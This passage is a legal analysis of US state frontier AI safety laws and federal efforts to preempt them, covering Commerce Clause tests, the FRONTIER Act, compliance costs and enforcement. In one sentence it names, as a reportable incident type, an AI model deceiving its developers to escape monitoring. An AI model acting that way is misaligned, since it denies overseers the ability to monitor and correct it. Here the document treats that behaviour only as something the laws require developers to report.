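A company in Seattle that wanted to sell its model only to customers in Denver would need the agency's approval, even if neither the company nor its customers had any connection with the state. This requirement closely resembles the one in *Edgar*, in which Illinois claimed the power to block share sales between outsiders. It also differs from the pork law, which survived because California never tried to decide what pork people could buy in Ohio.

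The burden would also be larger, more because a developer could not avoid this law by leaving the state than because of the cost of testing. Pork producers, by contrast, could avoid California's rule by giving up sales there. If ten states passed such laws, a refusal by any one of them would keep the model off the market in all fifty. A majority in *Edgar* considered the "nationwide reach" of the Illinois law an obvious burden on interstate commerce.

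| Test | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | Invented approval law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Passes | Passes, except perhaps the university exemption | Passes if the agency treats all companies alike |
| Control of conduct wholly outside the state | Probably passes if limited to companies active in California | Probably passes; doubtful for some open models | Probably fails |
| Excessive burden | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably fails |

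The state could argue that a dangerous model released in Denver might kill its own residents. That is a serious interest, and it would count for more if the agency had strong evidence about a particular model. But the law would stop every release, even of harmless models, while the agency decided.

If the law were reworded to require approval only before release "in this state", a company could sell its hosted model elsewhere while it waited. The law would resemble California's ban on selling certain pork and would have a good chance of surviving a Commerce Clause challenge, though the First Amendment problem of advance approval would remain. The change would make little difference for open models, because a developer cannot publish weights in forty-nine states and withhold them from the fiftieth. A state that wanted to control the release of open models would therefore have trouble avoiding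 a national rule.

### Whether Sacramento and Albany should set national policy

The policy objection does not depend on these tests. a16z's *Who Regulates AI* warns that a single large state "could set the rules for the nation". A Texan who dislikes SB 53 cannot vote against the California legislators who passed it. Justice Kavanaugh made a similar complaint in *Ross*, writing that California had tried to "unilaterally impose its moral and policy preferences" on the rest of the country. He also asked what would stop a state from banning fruit picked by immigrants without legal status, or goods made by workers who earn less than $20 an hour.

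The reasoning that protects California's SB 53 would also protect a disclosure law from a state whose politics SB 53's supporters dislike, such as one requiring developers to report how their models answer questions about abortion. Such a law might fail under the First Amendment, but probably not under the Commerce Clause.

The objection is weaker against disclosure requirements than against rules about what a model may do. Texans lose little when a company publishes its safety framework, which they can read as easily as Californians can, and they would also benefit from any reduction in catastrophic risk. It is therefore hard to argue that the frontier laws benefit California at the expense of other states. However, a benefit shared by the whole country is also a good reason to prefer a national rule set by Congress.

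Gorsuch told the pork producers to take their case to Congress, which had repeatedly declined to pass the law they wanted. AI companies that want one national rule could likewise ask Congress for it, even if a court refused to strike down a state law.

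## Federal preemption of state AI laws

Opponents of state AI laws who lose a Commerce Clause challenge in court can still defeat the laws by persuading Congress to preempt them. Since 2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to override these laws, each time on different terms.

### How federal law displaces state law

Congress can explicitly displace state law in a statute, which lawyers call express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.

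Courts can also infer preemption. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves states no room to regulate. The usual example is the safety of nuclear power plants. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver could not sue under local law over her car's lack of an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints.

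No federal statute regulates catastrophic risk from frontier models, so SB 53 does not conflict with a federal rule or intrude on a field that federal law occupies. Preempting the three frontier laws would require a new act of Congress.

Such an act could set a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states may require employers to pay more. A ceiling stops states from requiring more. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling. Industry groups that complain of a patchwork want a ceiling, since a floor would leave the differences between states in place.

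### What a president or an agency can do alone

An executive order does not bind California's attorney general, who can go on enforcing SB 53 until Congress or a court intervenes.

Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given them power over the subject. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency "literally has no power to act" without that authority. The same limit applied when the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and told states not to write their own. A federal appeals court struck down that instruction to states in 2019, and the Ninth Circuit let California's net neutrality law stand in 2022. An agency without authority to regulate AI models would likewise have trouble stopping states from regulating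 them.

The federal government can also attach conditions to the money it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. But Congress has to state its conditions clearly and relate them to the purpose of the money, and it may not coerce the states. In 2012 the Court held that threatening all of a state's Medicaid funding was coercive. A president can impose only conditions that a statute authorizes. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2018 that President Trump could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authorization from Congress.

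Congress may regulate people and companies, but it also may not preempt state laws by giving orders to state legislatures. For that reason, the Supreme Court in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. A federal law that only bans state AI laws closely resembles such an order. Its defenders would point to the Airline Deregulation Act, which the Court in *Murphy* read as giving airlines a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. A court could probably read an AI moratorium the same way, though the argument is easier when the federal law also contains rules for the companies.

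### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, contained no such rules. The House passed it in May 2025 as Section 43201(c) of a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, except laws that made AI easier to deploy.

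According to a critique on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, this would cover nearly everything a modern computer can do, from facial recognition to financial risk models, and the clause meant to preserve some state laws preserved none. The second claim is an opponent's reading of disputed language, but the moratorium was certainly broad. No state had yet enacted a frontier law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have been void from the start, along with hundreds of laws on other subjects.

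The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to accept the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in The New York Times, calling it too blunt. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose it.

Senators tried a five-year compromise and then removed the preemption provision on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection but warns that the pressure to centralize authority remains. The margin probably overstates the opposition, because supporters had little reason to vote to keep the provision once the compromise had failed. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it.

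Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws, using the annual defense bill. In November, 36 attorneys general signed a letter opposing the proposal, and the leaders dropped it, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported.

### Executive Order 14365

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most objectionable ones. It also threatened to withhold money from a broadband program and other grants from states with listed laws. ABC News reports that the targets were laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and that the White House promised to spare those protecting children and consumers or preventing fraud.

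The order created no new ground for a lawsuit. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and for the frontier laws the available arguments concern compelled speech and interstate commerce. The threat to withhold broadband funding has an even weaker legal basis. Congress created the broadband program to bring internet service to places without it, and a governor could reasonably question whether any statute makes the money conditional on a state's AI policy.

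There is little sign that the order's funding threat deterred states, though even a weak threat can work if states would rather not risk the money. ABC News found in June 2026 that the White House had given no indication of suing a state over an AI law or withholding funds under the order. Legislators, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," said Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic senator who sponsored SB 315.

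### The Colorado case

The Justice Department did, however, join a lawsuit that xAI had brought against Colorado's AI Act, SB24-205. The 2024 act applied to software that helps decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a university place. It required developers and users of such software to disclose information about it and prevent discrimination. The legislature had already postponed the act to 30 June 2026 when xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April (*xAI v. Weiser*). xAI made free speech and Commerce Clause claims, among others.

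About two weeks later, the Justice Department announced that it was intervening, arguing that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. It objected to the act's requirement that companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, which is when a neutral practice affects one race or sex worse than another. It also objected to the act's exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or to "redress historic discrimination".

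The department argues that a developer can even out results between groups only by taking race and sex into account, so the state was in effect requiring companies to classify people. Courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications, which makes the exemption for diversity hard to defend. The objection to disparate impact is more contestable, because federal employment law has prohibited some practices with a disparate impact since the 1970s, and the department's theory would cast doubt on that law as well.

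Enforcement was paused and the legislature then replaced the act with SB 189, so the provisions that xAI and the department challenged never took effect, and no court appears to have ruled on whether they were constitutional. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes the new statute as less onerous and friendlier to business.

The administration could fairly call that a success, but it is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed. Legislators had been uneasy about the act long before April, as the postponement shows.

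The case has very little bearing on frontier safety laws. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 classify companies by computing power and revenue, and they do not mention race or sex or specify what a model's answers should be. Under the Equal Protection Clause, such economic distinctions need only a rational basis, and courts almost always find one.

Neither the Justice Department nor any company appears to have sued over those three laws by early December 2026. The department may have held back partly because the administration's view of the risks changed. Bullock dates the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. In June the White House ordered a voluntary program for testing frontier models before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from another Anthropic model, Fable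 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Having done this, the administration would find it awkward to argue in court that requiring a published safety plan is too burdensome.

### From the White House framework to the House draft

In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a light national standard. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumers and children, their zoning powers over data centers, and control of their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House described as "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

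That line would affect the frontier laws most, because SB 53 mostly covers what a developer does before anyone uses the model, whereas rules on how landlords or employers use AI govern conduct within the state's borders.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a similar distinction on 4 June 2026 in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, but the new draft offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. It copied much of SB 53, sometimes almost word for word, and added licensed outside auditors who would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate. The sponsors wrote in an op-ed that "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

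In return, states could not have kept or enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. This ban would have expired after three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office lists exceptions for generally applicable laws, common law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. Under the common law exception, an injured person could still have sued a developer for negligence.

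Critics and sponsors disagreed about how much state law the draft would displace. Trahan's office said it would displace a California law on training data and part of another on watermarks, and that the frontier laws would be "federalized" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

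Bullock expected courts to go much further. No existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no precedent on its exact meaning, but courts interpreting similar wording have asked what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs too sick to walk. Federal law barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court found that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state rule on chatbots that a company can obey only by retraining its model might count as a rule about development. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace both Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and Colorado's new SB 189.

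This seems the better reading of the text. The sponsors' narrower description was probably sincere, but a court would have had to apply the words in the statute.

More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Bullock worried mainly that states might want stronger laws in 2027 or 2028, as models became more dangerous, and that the draft would prevent them.

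But Bullock also thought the federal duties were better than the states'. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only superficially, and California has no realistic way to demand more. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for these documents. It might not have done so, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

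### Which state duties the June draft would have displaced

The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model "prior to its deployment", including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. But its effect on individual duties would have differed among the three laws. The table assumes that deployment means making a model available to others, as it does in the state laws.

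| State duty | Displaced? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, nearly all of it | It governs testing and the decision to release |
| Third-party audit (Illinois) | Yes | It mainly checks compliance with the framework |
| Risk summaries in transparency reports | Probably | They report on tests done before release |
| Basic facts in transparency reports | Probably not | They describe a product on offer |
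| Summaries of risk from internal use | Probably | A model in internal use is still undeployed |
| Incident reports | Doubtful | Many incidents happen after release, and a theft is not the developer's act |
| Ban on misleading statements | Partly | It covers statements about both testing and released models |
| Whistleblower protection (California, Illinois) | Probably not | It regulates employment |
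| Ownership statement and fee (New York, Illinois) | Probably not | They concern the company, not the model |

The first two rows most clearly fit the definition. A state that requires a developer to write down its safety thresholds and follow them is also regulating how the developer decides "whether an artificial intelligence model satisfies" those thresholds, which is almost exactly what the definition covered.

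Incident reporting is the hardest to classify. If someone stole the weights of an unreleased model and people were hurt as a result, the theft would have happened before deployment, but the company would not have carried it out or directed it, and reporting it would not change how the company trains models. Under the text, New York could probably have kept its 72-hour deadline alongside the federal 15-day deadline, and the developer would have had to file twice. The sponsors clearly did not want that. A company would have argued that a second deadline obstructed the federal scheme, but meeting the shorter deadline is possible, and Congress had left states free to regulate what happens after deployment.

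The basic facts in a transparency report raise a similar problem. Trahan's office thought California's training data law would be preempted, though it too only requires developers to publish information. But a summary of training data describes how the developer made the model, whereas basic facts such as the supported languages describe the product customers are getting.

The draft protected only whistleblowers who reported a violation of federal law. California and Illinois also protect employees who report a specific and substantial danger, even if it breaks no law. An engineer who warned officials about such a danger could have lost that protection if a court had read the preemption clause broadly enough to displace the state provisions.

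The draft would have replaced most of the state requirements it preempted with federal ones, some of them stricter. It required audits every six months instead of once a year, and the audits would have tested whether a company's safeguards were adequate as well as whether the company was honest about them. But its list of reportable incidents left out models deceiving their developers to escape monitoring, which all three states include.

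### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the draft in seven weeks and introduced the result, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. The bill would preempt state laws on outside audits, incident reports, and publishing information about catastrophic risk, rather than all state laws on AI development (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). States could still protect minors, regulate users of AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

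The bill also put deceptive models back on the list of reportable incidents and changed which companies have the heavier duties. A developer would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up with $60 million in revenue that spent $1 billion on AI development has only the lighter duties under state law but would have to publish a framework under the federal bill. By contrast, a company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent only $200 million on AI development would no longer have to publish one.

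The Commerce Department could suspend a model for 45 days, and then for renewable 90-day periods, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would be the only way the federal government could restrict a model on that ground, so officials could not use another statute as they did in June.

Several critics changed their minds. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, quotes Bullock as calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

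Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected because preemption would begin at once, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop, and because the bill, unlike the June draft, has no expiry date. The group also feared that the clause might affect patient and consumer safety laws. The text gives this concern some support, since its paragraph on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and is not clearly limited to catastrophes. A state that required developers to report dangerous medical advice from a chatbot could therefore face a challenge.

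The word "new" in the main clause is also ambiguous. The clause stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says it is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so its obligations would not be new in the ordinary sense by the time Congress passed the bill. "New" could instead mean additional to the federal duties. That is probably what the drafters intended, but King describes the bill as taking precedence over "new state laws". California would certainly argue that its law survived, though Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

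The list of subjects also omits a duty of care, which industry may not like. If a state required developers to take reasonable care before releasing a model, as SB 1047 would have done, the FRONTIER Act would not expressly displace that law. A developer could argue that the law conflicted with the federal system of audits, and might win. The bill would clearly override the disclosure rules that leading laboratories have accepted, but it might still let states impose the duty that most of the industry fought. Developers could more easily challenge a requirement that a state approve each model before release, because the bill's audit provision expressly covers approvals.

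### Prospects after the midterm elections

The bill went to two House committees the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would override state AI laws but also create a federal duty of care and let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in court. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts.

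In November, Amodei proposed a federal law of comparable strength, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The White House was already skeptical in June of any approach with strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

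Supporters of preemption now have to offer more in return for it. In 2025 they offered nothing. By September 2026 senators were discussing a duty of care, which OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had fought in California two years earlier. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and they have little reason to accept less. A bill also needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Hashim seems right that strong federal legislation became much more likely after the elections, but it was unlikely before them.

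A moratorium that adds no federal duties now looks very unlikely. A narrower bill that replaces the frontier laws with stronger federal duties has a better chance, and some supporters of the state laws would welcome it. The RAISE Act and most of SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets. Developers will therefore already be complying with all three states' laws when that Congress votes on any such bill.

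## Differences between state laws and the cost of compliance

Supporters of a federal ceiling usually start from the patchwork objection, that a company selling one AI model across the country should not have to follow different rules in every state. The objection combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that state laws conflict, so a company cannot obey one without breaking another. The second is that a company can obey all of them, but the combined burden is too high because it must meet the strictest version of each rule and fill in every state's forms.

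Thierer made both claims in the same testimony, warning of conflicting policies and saying that firms would have to meet "the most aggressive regulatory baseline". The claims don't fit together well, because if meeting one state's baseline is enough everywhere, companies in practice have a uniform rule, though they may find it too strict and most states may never have voted for it.

### Whether the three laws conflict

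Two laws conflict when a company cannot comply with both. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not conflict in this way. They would if, for example, one state required developers to publish their test questions about biological weapons and another forbade it. The mudguard rules that the Supreme Court considered in 1959 came close to such a conflict, because a truck needed different equipment on each side of a state line.

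| Difference | Can one compliance program satisfy all three states? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Incident deadline of 15 days or 72 hours | Yes, by reporting within 72 hours everywhere | Less time to investigate before reporting |
| Different agencies receive incident reports | Yes, with one set of facts sent to each | Extra filings |
| Schedule for summaries of risk from internal use | Yes, by sending them to every state each quarter | Perhaps more summaries than California alone would need |
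| Machine-readable risk summaries (Illinois) | Yes, by using the same file everywhere | Very little |
| Whistleblower rules (California, Illinois) | Yes, by giving New York staff the same protection | Very little |
| Yearly audit (Illinois) | Yes, since no other state forbids one | The auditor's fee and staff time |
| Ownership statements (New York, Illinois) | Only with separate filings | A fee in each state |
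| Meaning of "deploy" | Yes, by publishing at the earlier date | An occasional early report |

The last row shows a difference in what counts as deployment. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, giving a model to outsiders mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" it does not count. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) omits "researching" from its version of this exception. A developer that lends an unreleased model to a university laboratory might therefore have to publish a transparency report under New York law before Illinois law requires one. Publishing the report by the earlier date satisfies both laws.

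The enacted state frontier laws do not conflict with one another, but their compliance costs do add up. A company's yearly cost is roughly the cost of meeting the strictest duties plus the cost of separate paperwork for each state. If the paperwork took 100 hours per state each year (a figure invented for illustration), three states would require 300 hours and fifty would require 5,000, or about two and a half full-time employees. That would be a minor burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

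The strictest duties matter more because any state can add one, as Illinois did with its audit requirement. New York could create further differences through its rulemaking power, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad.

A pending Michigan bill would differ more. According to CSIS, it would cover models that cost over $5 million in computing power if the developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous year, and it would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. A company could comply with both the bill and the other three laws, but it would need a different test to determine whether the bill covered it.

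### A national framework or a patchwork

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three statutes a "de facto national compliance standard", since developers will offer their models in these states anyway. Crowell & Moring calls them "essentially a national framework" and advises clients to build a single program for all three. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers start preparing for Illinois by checking the documents they already have for California or New York. This advice is fairly good evidence that the laws' requirements overlap, because law firms would earn more if every state needed its own program.

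OpenAI has acted on the same view. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, it published a governance framework designed to match all three states' requirements, according to Crowell & Moring.

Other firms stress the differences. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says New York's law creates "another unique state standard" and gives the 72-hour deadline as an example. That is accurate, but the two deadlines do not conflict. Levi and colleagues, who wrote of an "emerging patchwork", overstated the differences between the laws by saying New York's had a threshold of 100 casualties and a condition of $100 million in computing costs, both of which New York had repealed in March. Even so, they advised developers to work out how an Illinois compliance program could fit into their existing ones.

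CSIS made the opposite error, attributing California's 15-day reporting period to Illinois. Specialists confuse the details of these three nearly identical statutes, so keeping track of them does take some effort. That effort is a better argument for uniform law than the supposed conflicts between the statutes.

Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, makes a different complaint. Its *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) accepts that the states share a template but says the laws affect companies that build on large models. The statutes give those companies no duties, so they could be affected only if developers raised prices or delayed releases. The effect on start-ups therefore also depends on the size of the developers' own costs.

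### What the counts of state AI bills measure

Critics of state regulation often cite the number of bills. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislatures, counted fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. These figures include bills introduced on any AI subject, and most bills fail. Nearly 100 of the 2024 bills, or about 16%, became law. Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University found almost the same share over a longer period, with 142 of nearly 900 bills passing between 2019 and 2024. Many of those covered subjects such as study commissions and the government's own use of AI.

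The total also depends on which bills are counted. A tracker from IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists only bills that apply to private companies across different industries, so it leaves out most bills on health care or chatbots. Duplicates can also inflate the total. New York's legislature usually gives the Senate and Assembly versions of a bill separate numbers, so the RAISE Act and its amendment had four numbers but produced one set of rules.

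*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, provides the best recent count of enacted state AI laws, with 159 in 2025 and 109 in the first half of 2026. Only California's and New York's laws imposed the full set of duties on frontier developers, and Illinois enacted a third such law a few days after the count ended. Those three make up roughly 1% of the total of about 270. Connecticut also passed whistleblower protection for employees of frontier developers, without the other duties.

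Companion chatbots were the most common subject of state AI legislation in 2026, with over 100 bills and 14 new laws. Other laws restricted health insurers' use of AI or prices that software adjusts for each customer.

The large totals are somewhat relevant to frontier developers, since some of them also run chatbots for the public. The patchwork objection may be stronger for chatbots, because Brennen finds that Republican-backed bills tend to demand stricter age checks and more parental oversight than Democratic ones. Those differences are a reason to harmonize chatbot laws, but they give Congress no particular reason to displace SB 53.

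### Estimates of what compliance costs

No developer appears to have published its costs of complying with SB 53, although the law has been in force for eleven months. The available estimates are for other rules or earlier versions of these laws.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, 2024 | Proposed federal reporting rule | 5,000 hours a year for all companies together | Not explained |
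| Rinehart, March 2025 | The same rule | 280 to 1,140 hours per company in the first year | Asked three chatbots |
| Rinehart, June 2025 | An early RAISE text | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 | Asked chatbots |
| California Assembly, August 2025 | SB 53 as of July 2025 | $1.1 million, then $2 million a year, for the state's Justice Department | The department's own staffing estimate |

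The closest official estimate of compliance costs comes from the Commerce Department, though it gave no dollar figure. The department's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would have applied to anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations or operating a very large computing cluster. They would have had to notify the department every quarter and answer its questions about security and safety tests within 30 days. The department estimated that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies. President Trump later revoked the executive order on which the rule was based.

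In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) divided the 5,000 hours among 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Five companies would each have 1,000 hours. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA told the department that its figure was much too low. They had an interest in a higher figure, but official estimates of paperwork are often inaccurate. A federal review in 2018 found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by over 12 million hours.

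Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours compliance would take. He concluded that the official estimates were probably too low, but the answers for the federal rule were mixed. Claude's was more than three times the official figure, Grok's was close to it and ChatGPT's was below it. A chatbot has no records of how many hours compliance took at a real company, so these answers are closer to educated guesses than measurements. Rinehart calls all such estimates "heroic" and does not present the chatbots' answers as definitive.

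Rinehart (2025) used the same method in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* to produce the only estimate of the cost of complying with the RAISE Act. Rinehart gave the chatbots a version that required audits and five years of testing records and banned unreasonably risky releases. The figures are probably too high for the final act, which has none of these provisions, though it does require developers to keep unredacted versions of published documents for five years.

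Even the highest estimate, 2,810 hours, would be a small expense for a large developer. At $400 an hour, a high rate for in-house staff, it would come to about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of $500 million in revenue. These estimates leave out the costs that could seriously hurt a developer, such as a delayed release.

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimated only what the bill would cost the state, mainly for eight staff at its Justice Department. The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, which included audits and sent incident reports to a different agency than the final law does. State costs matter to companies in New York and Illinois, where large frontier developers pay for administration. If a state office cost $2 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would pay $400,000, which could easily be more than they spend on writing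 the reports.

Much larger totals in this debate come from laws that cover many more businesses. Economists at a Berkeley consulting firm and California State University estimated that risk assessments alone under California's new privacy rules would cost $207 million in the first year. That is the average of three scenarios covering between about 13,000 and 52,000 businesses, and the cost per business was only $6,768. Frontier laws cost each company more but apply to only a handful of companies.

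None of the cost estimates for frontier developers includes the yearly audit that Illinois requires, which Crowell & Moring considers the most demanding duty in the three laws. There seems to be no public estimate of what the audit would cost.

### What developers already do, and the European code

The cost of complying with a law is what a company spends because of it, not everything it spends on safety. A developer that already wrote a safety framework and published system cards needs to add state filings, faster incident reporting and lawyers to check documents that are now binding. The lawyers may cost the most. Compliance can also be cheap for a company that does little safety work. Bullock observed that xAI meets SB 53's requirements with a superficial framework.

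The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI further reduces the additional cost for developers that follow it. According to CSIS, Oxford researchers found a great deal of alignment in 2025 between the code's safety measures and companies' published frameworks. Like the state laws, the code calls for developers to assess severe risks, reduce them, protect model weights and report serious incidents. It also covers some risks that the state laws omit, such as large-scale manipulation. Steptoe advised clients to consider SB 53 and the EU's AI Act together.

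Following the European code is not enough to comply with the state laws. The code allows ten days to report a death, so a developer that waited that long after losing control of a model would break New York's 72-hour rule. For a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the code allows only two days. A company subject to both would have to meet the shorter deadline for each type of incident.

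The laws also add more cost for companies that had done less safety work. CSIS cites a 2025 safety index in which only three of seven leading firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. If the laws lead the other four to start such testing, those firms will face substantial costs, but the spending would be as much a benefit of the laws as a burden.

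### Accepting another government's rules

States can reduce duplication without federal preemption, since all three laws let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own, at least for incident reporting. In California, that standard can be a law, regulation or guidance document, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. Under New York's law, the standard need not require a report to New York, so one report to the federal government could replace separate reports to the states.

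A federal agency could make this work without a new act of Congress, because a guidance document is enough. President Trump's December 2025 order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override state laws. Crowell & Moring doubted that such a standard could override them without clear authority from Congress. Even if it could not, California and New York could choose to accept it.

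However, the federal standard would have to match the strictest state's. A 15-day federal deadline would probably be equivalent to California's but not to New York's. Illinois would also require equivalent audits. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that a developer that opts for a federal standard and then fails to meet it violates Illinois law.

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still pending, OpenAI made a broader proposal that California treat any developer as compliant if that developer had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 3444, the failed Illinois bill that OpenAI later backed, had a similar clause.

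OpenAI's proposal would have saved companies some work, but it had a serious weakness: exemption depended mainly on whether a company had signed up to another standard, rather than on whether that standard was equivalent, which is the test in SB 53. By mid-2026, according to CSIS, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had testing agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If California had accepted such agreements, most of the leading American developers could have been exempt from SB 53 without publishing anything. A narrower version that accepted the European code only for the duties it matches would have been more defensible.

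So far, states have kept their laws aligned mostly by copying another state's text. In September 2025 Governor Hochul complained that it was hard for companies when each state had its own rules. According to MultiState, she then reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor settled on a mixture of the two texts. IAPP's *The new frontier* (2026) calls the result a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's lead.

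The states' definitions could diverge, however. California must review its own every year. If its legislature raised the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, New York and Illinois would still use 10^26 until they changed their laws. A developer between the two thresholds would then have duties in New York and Illinois but not in California.

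## Enforcement by attorneys general, auditors and private plaintiffs

Estimates of compliance costs assume that developers comply. A developer that ignored a frontier law would avoid those costs but risk a penalty, so the laws' effect depends on who looks for violations and what happens when they find one.

### Who can enforce the laws

In California, New York and Illinois, the state attorney general sues for the main penalties. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical safety incident, or does not follow its own safety framework. Members of the public cannot sue over any of these failures.

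| Who | Powers under the frontier laws | Powers under other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Seek civil penalties from large frontier developers | Sue over unfair or deceptive business practices and public nuisances |
| State agency that receives filings | Collect reports; in New York and Illinois, also enforce the ownership filings | Few that matter here |
| Auditor (Illinois, from 2028) | Check compliance and report on it, without power to punish | None |
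| Employee of a developer | Sue over retaliation (California, Illinois) | Use general labor law |
| Person injured by a model | None | Sue for negligence |
| Advocacy group | Complain to the attorney general | Sue if it can show an injury of its own |

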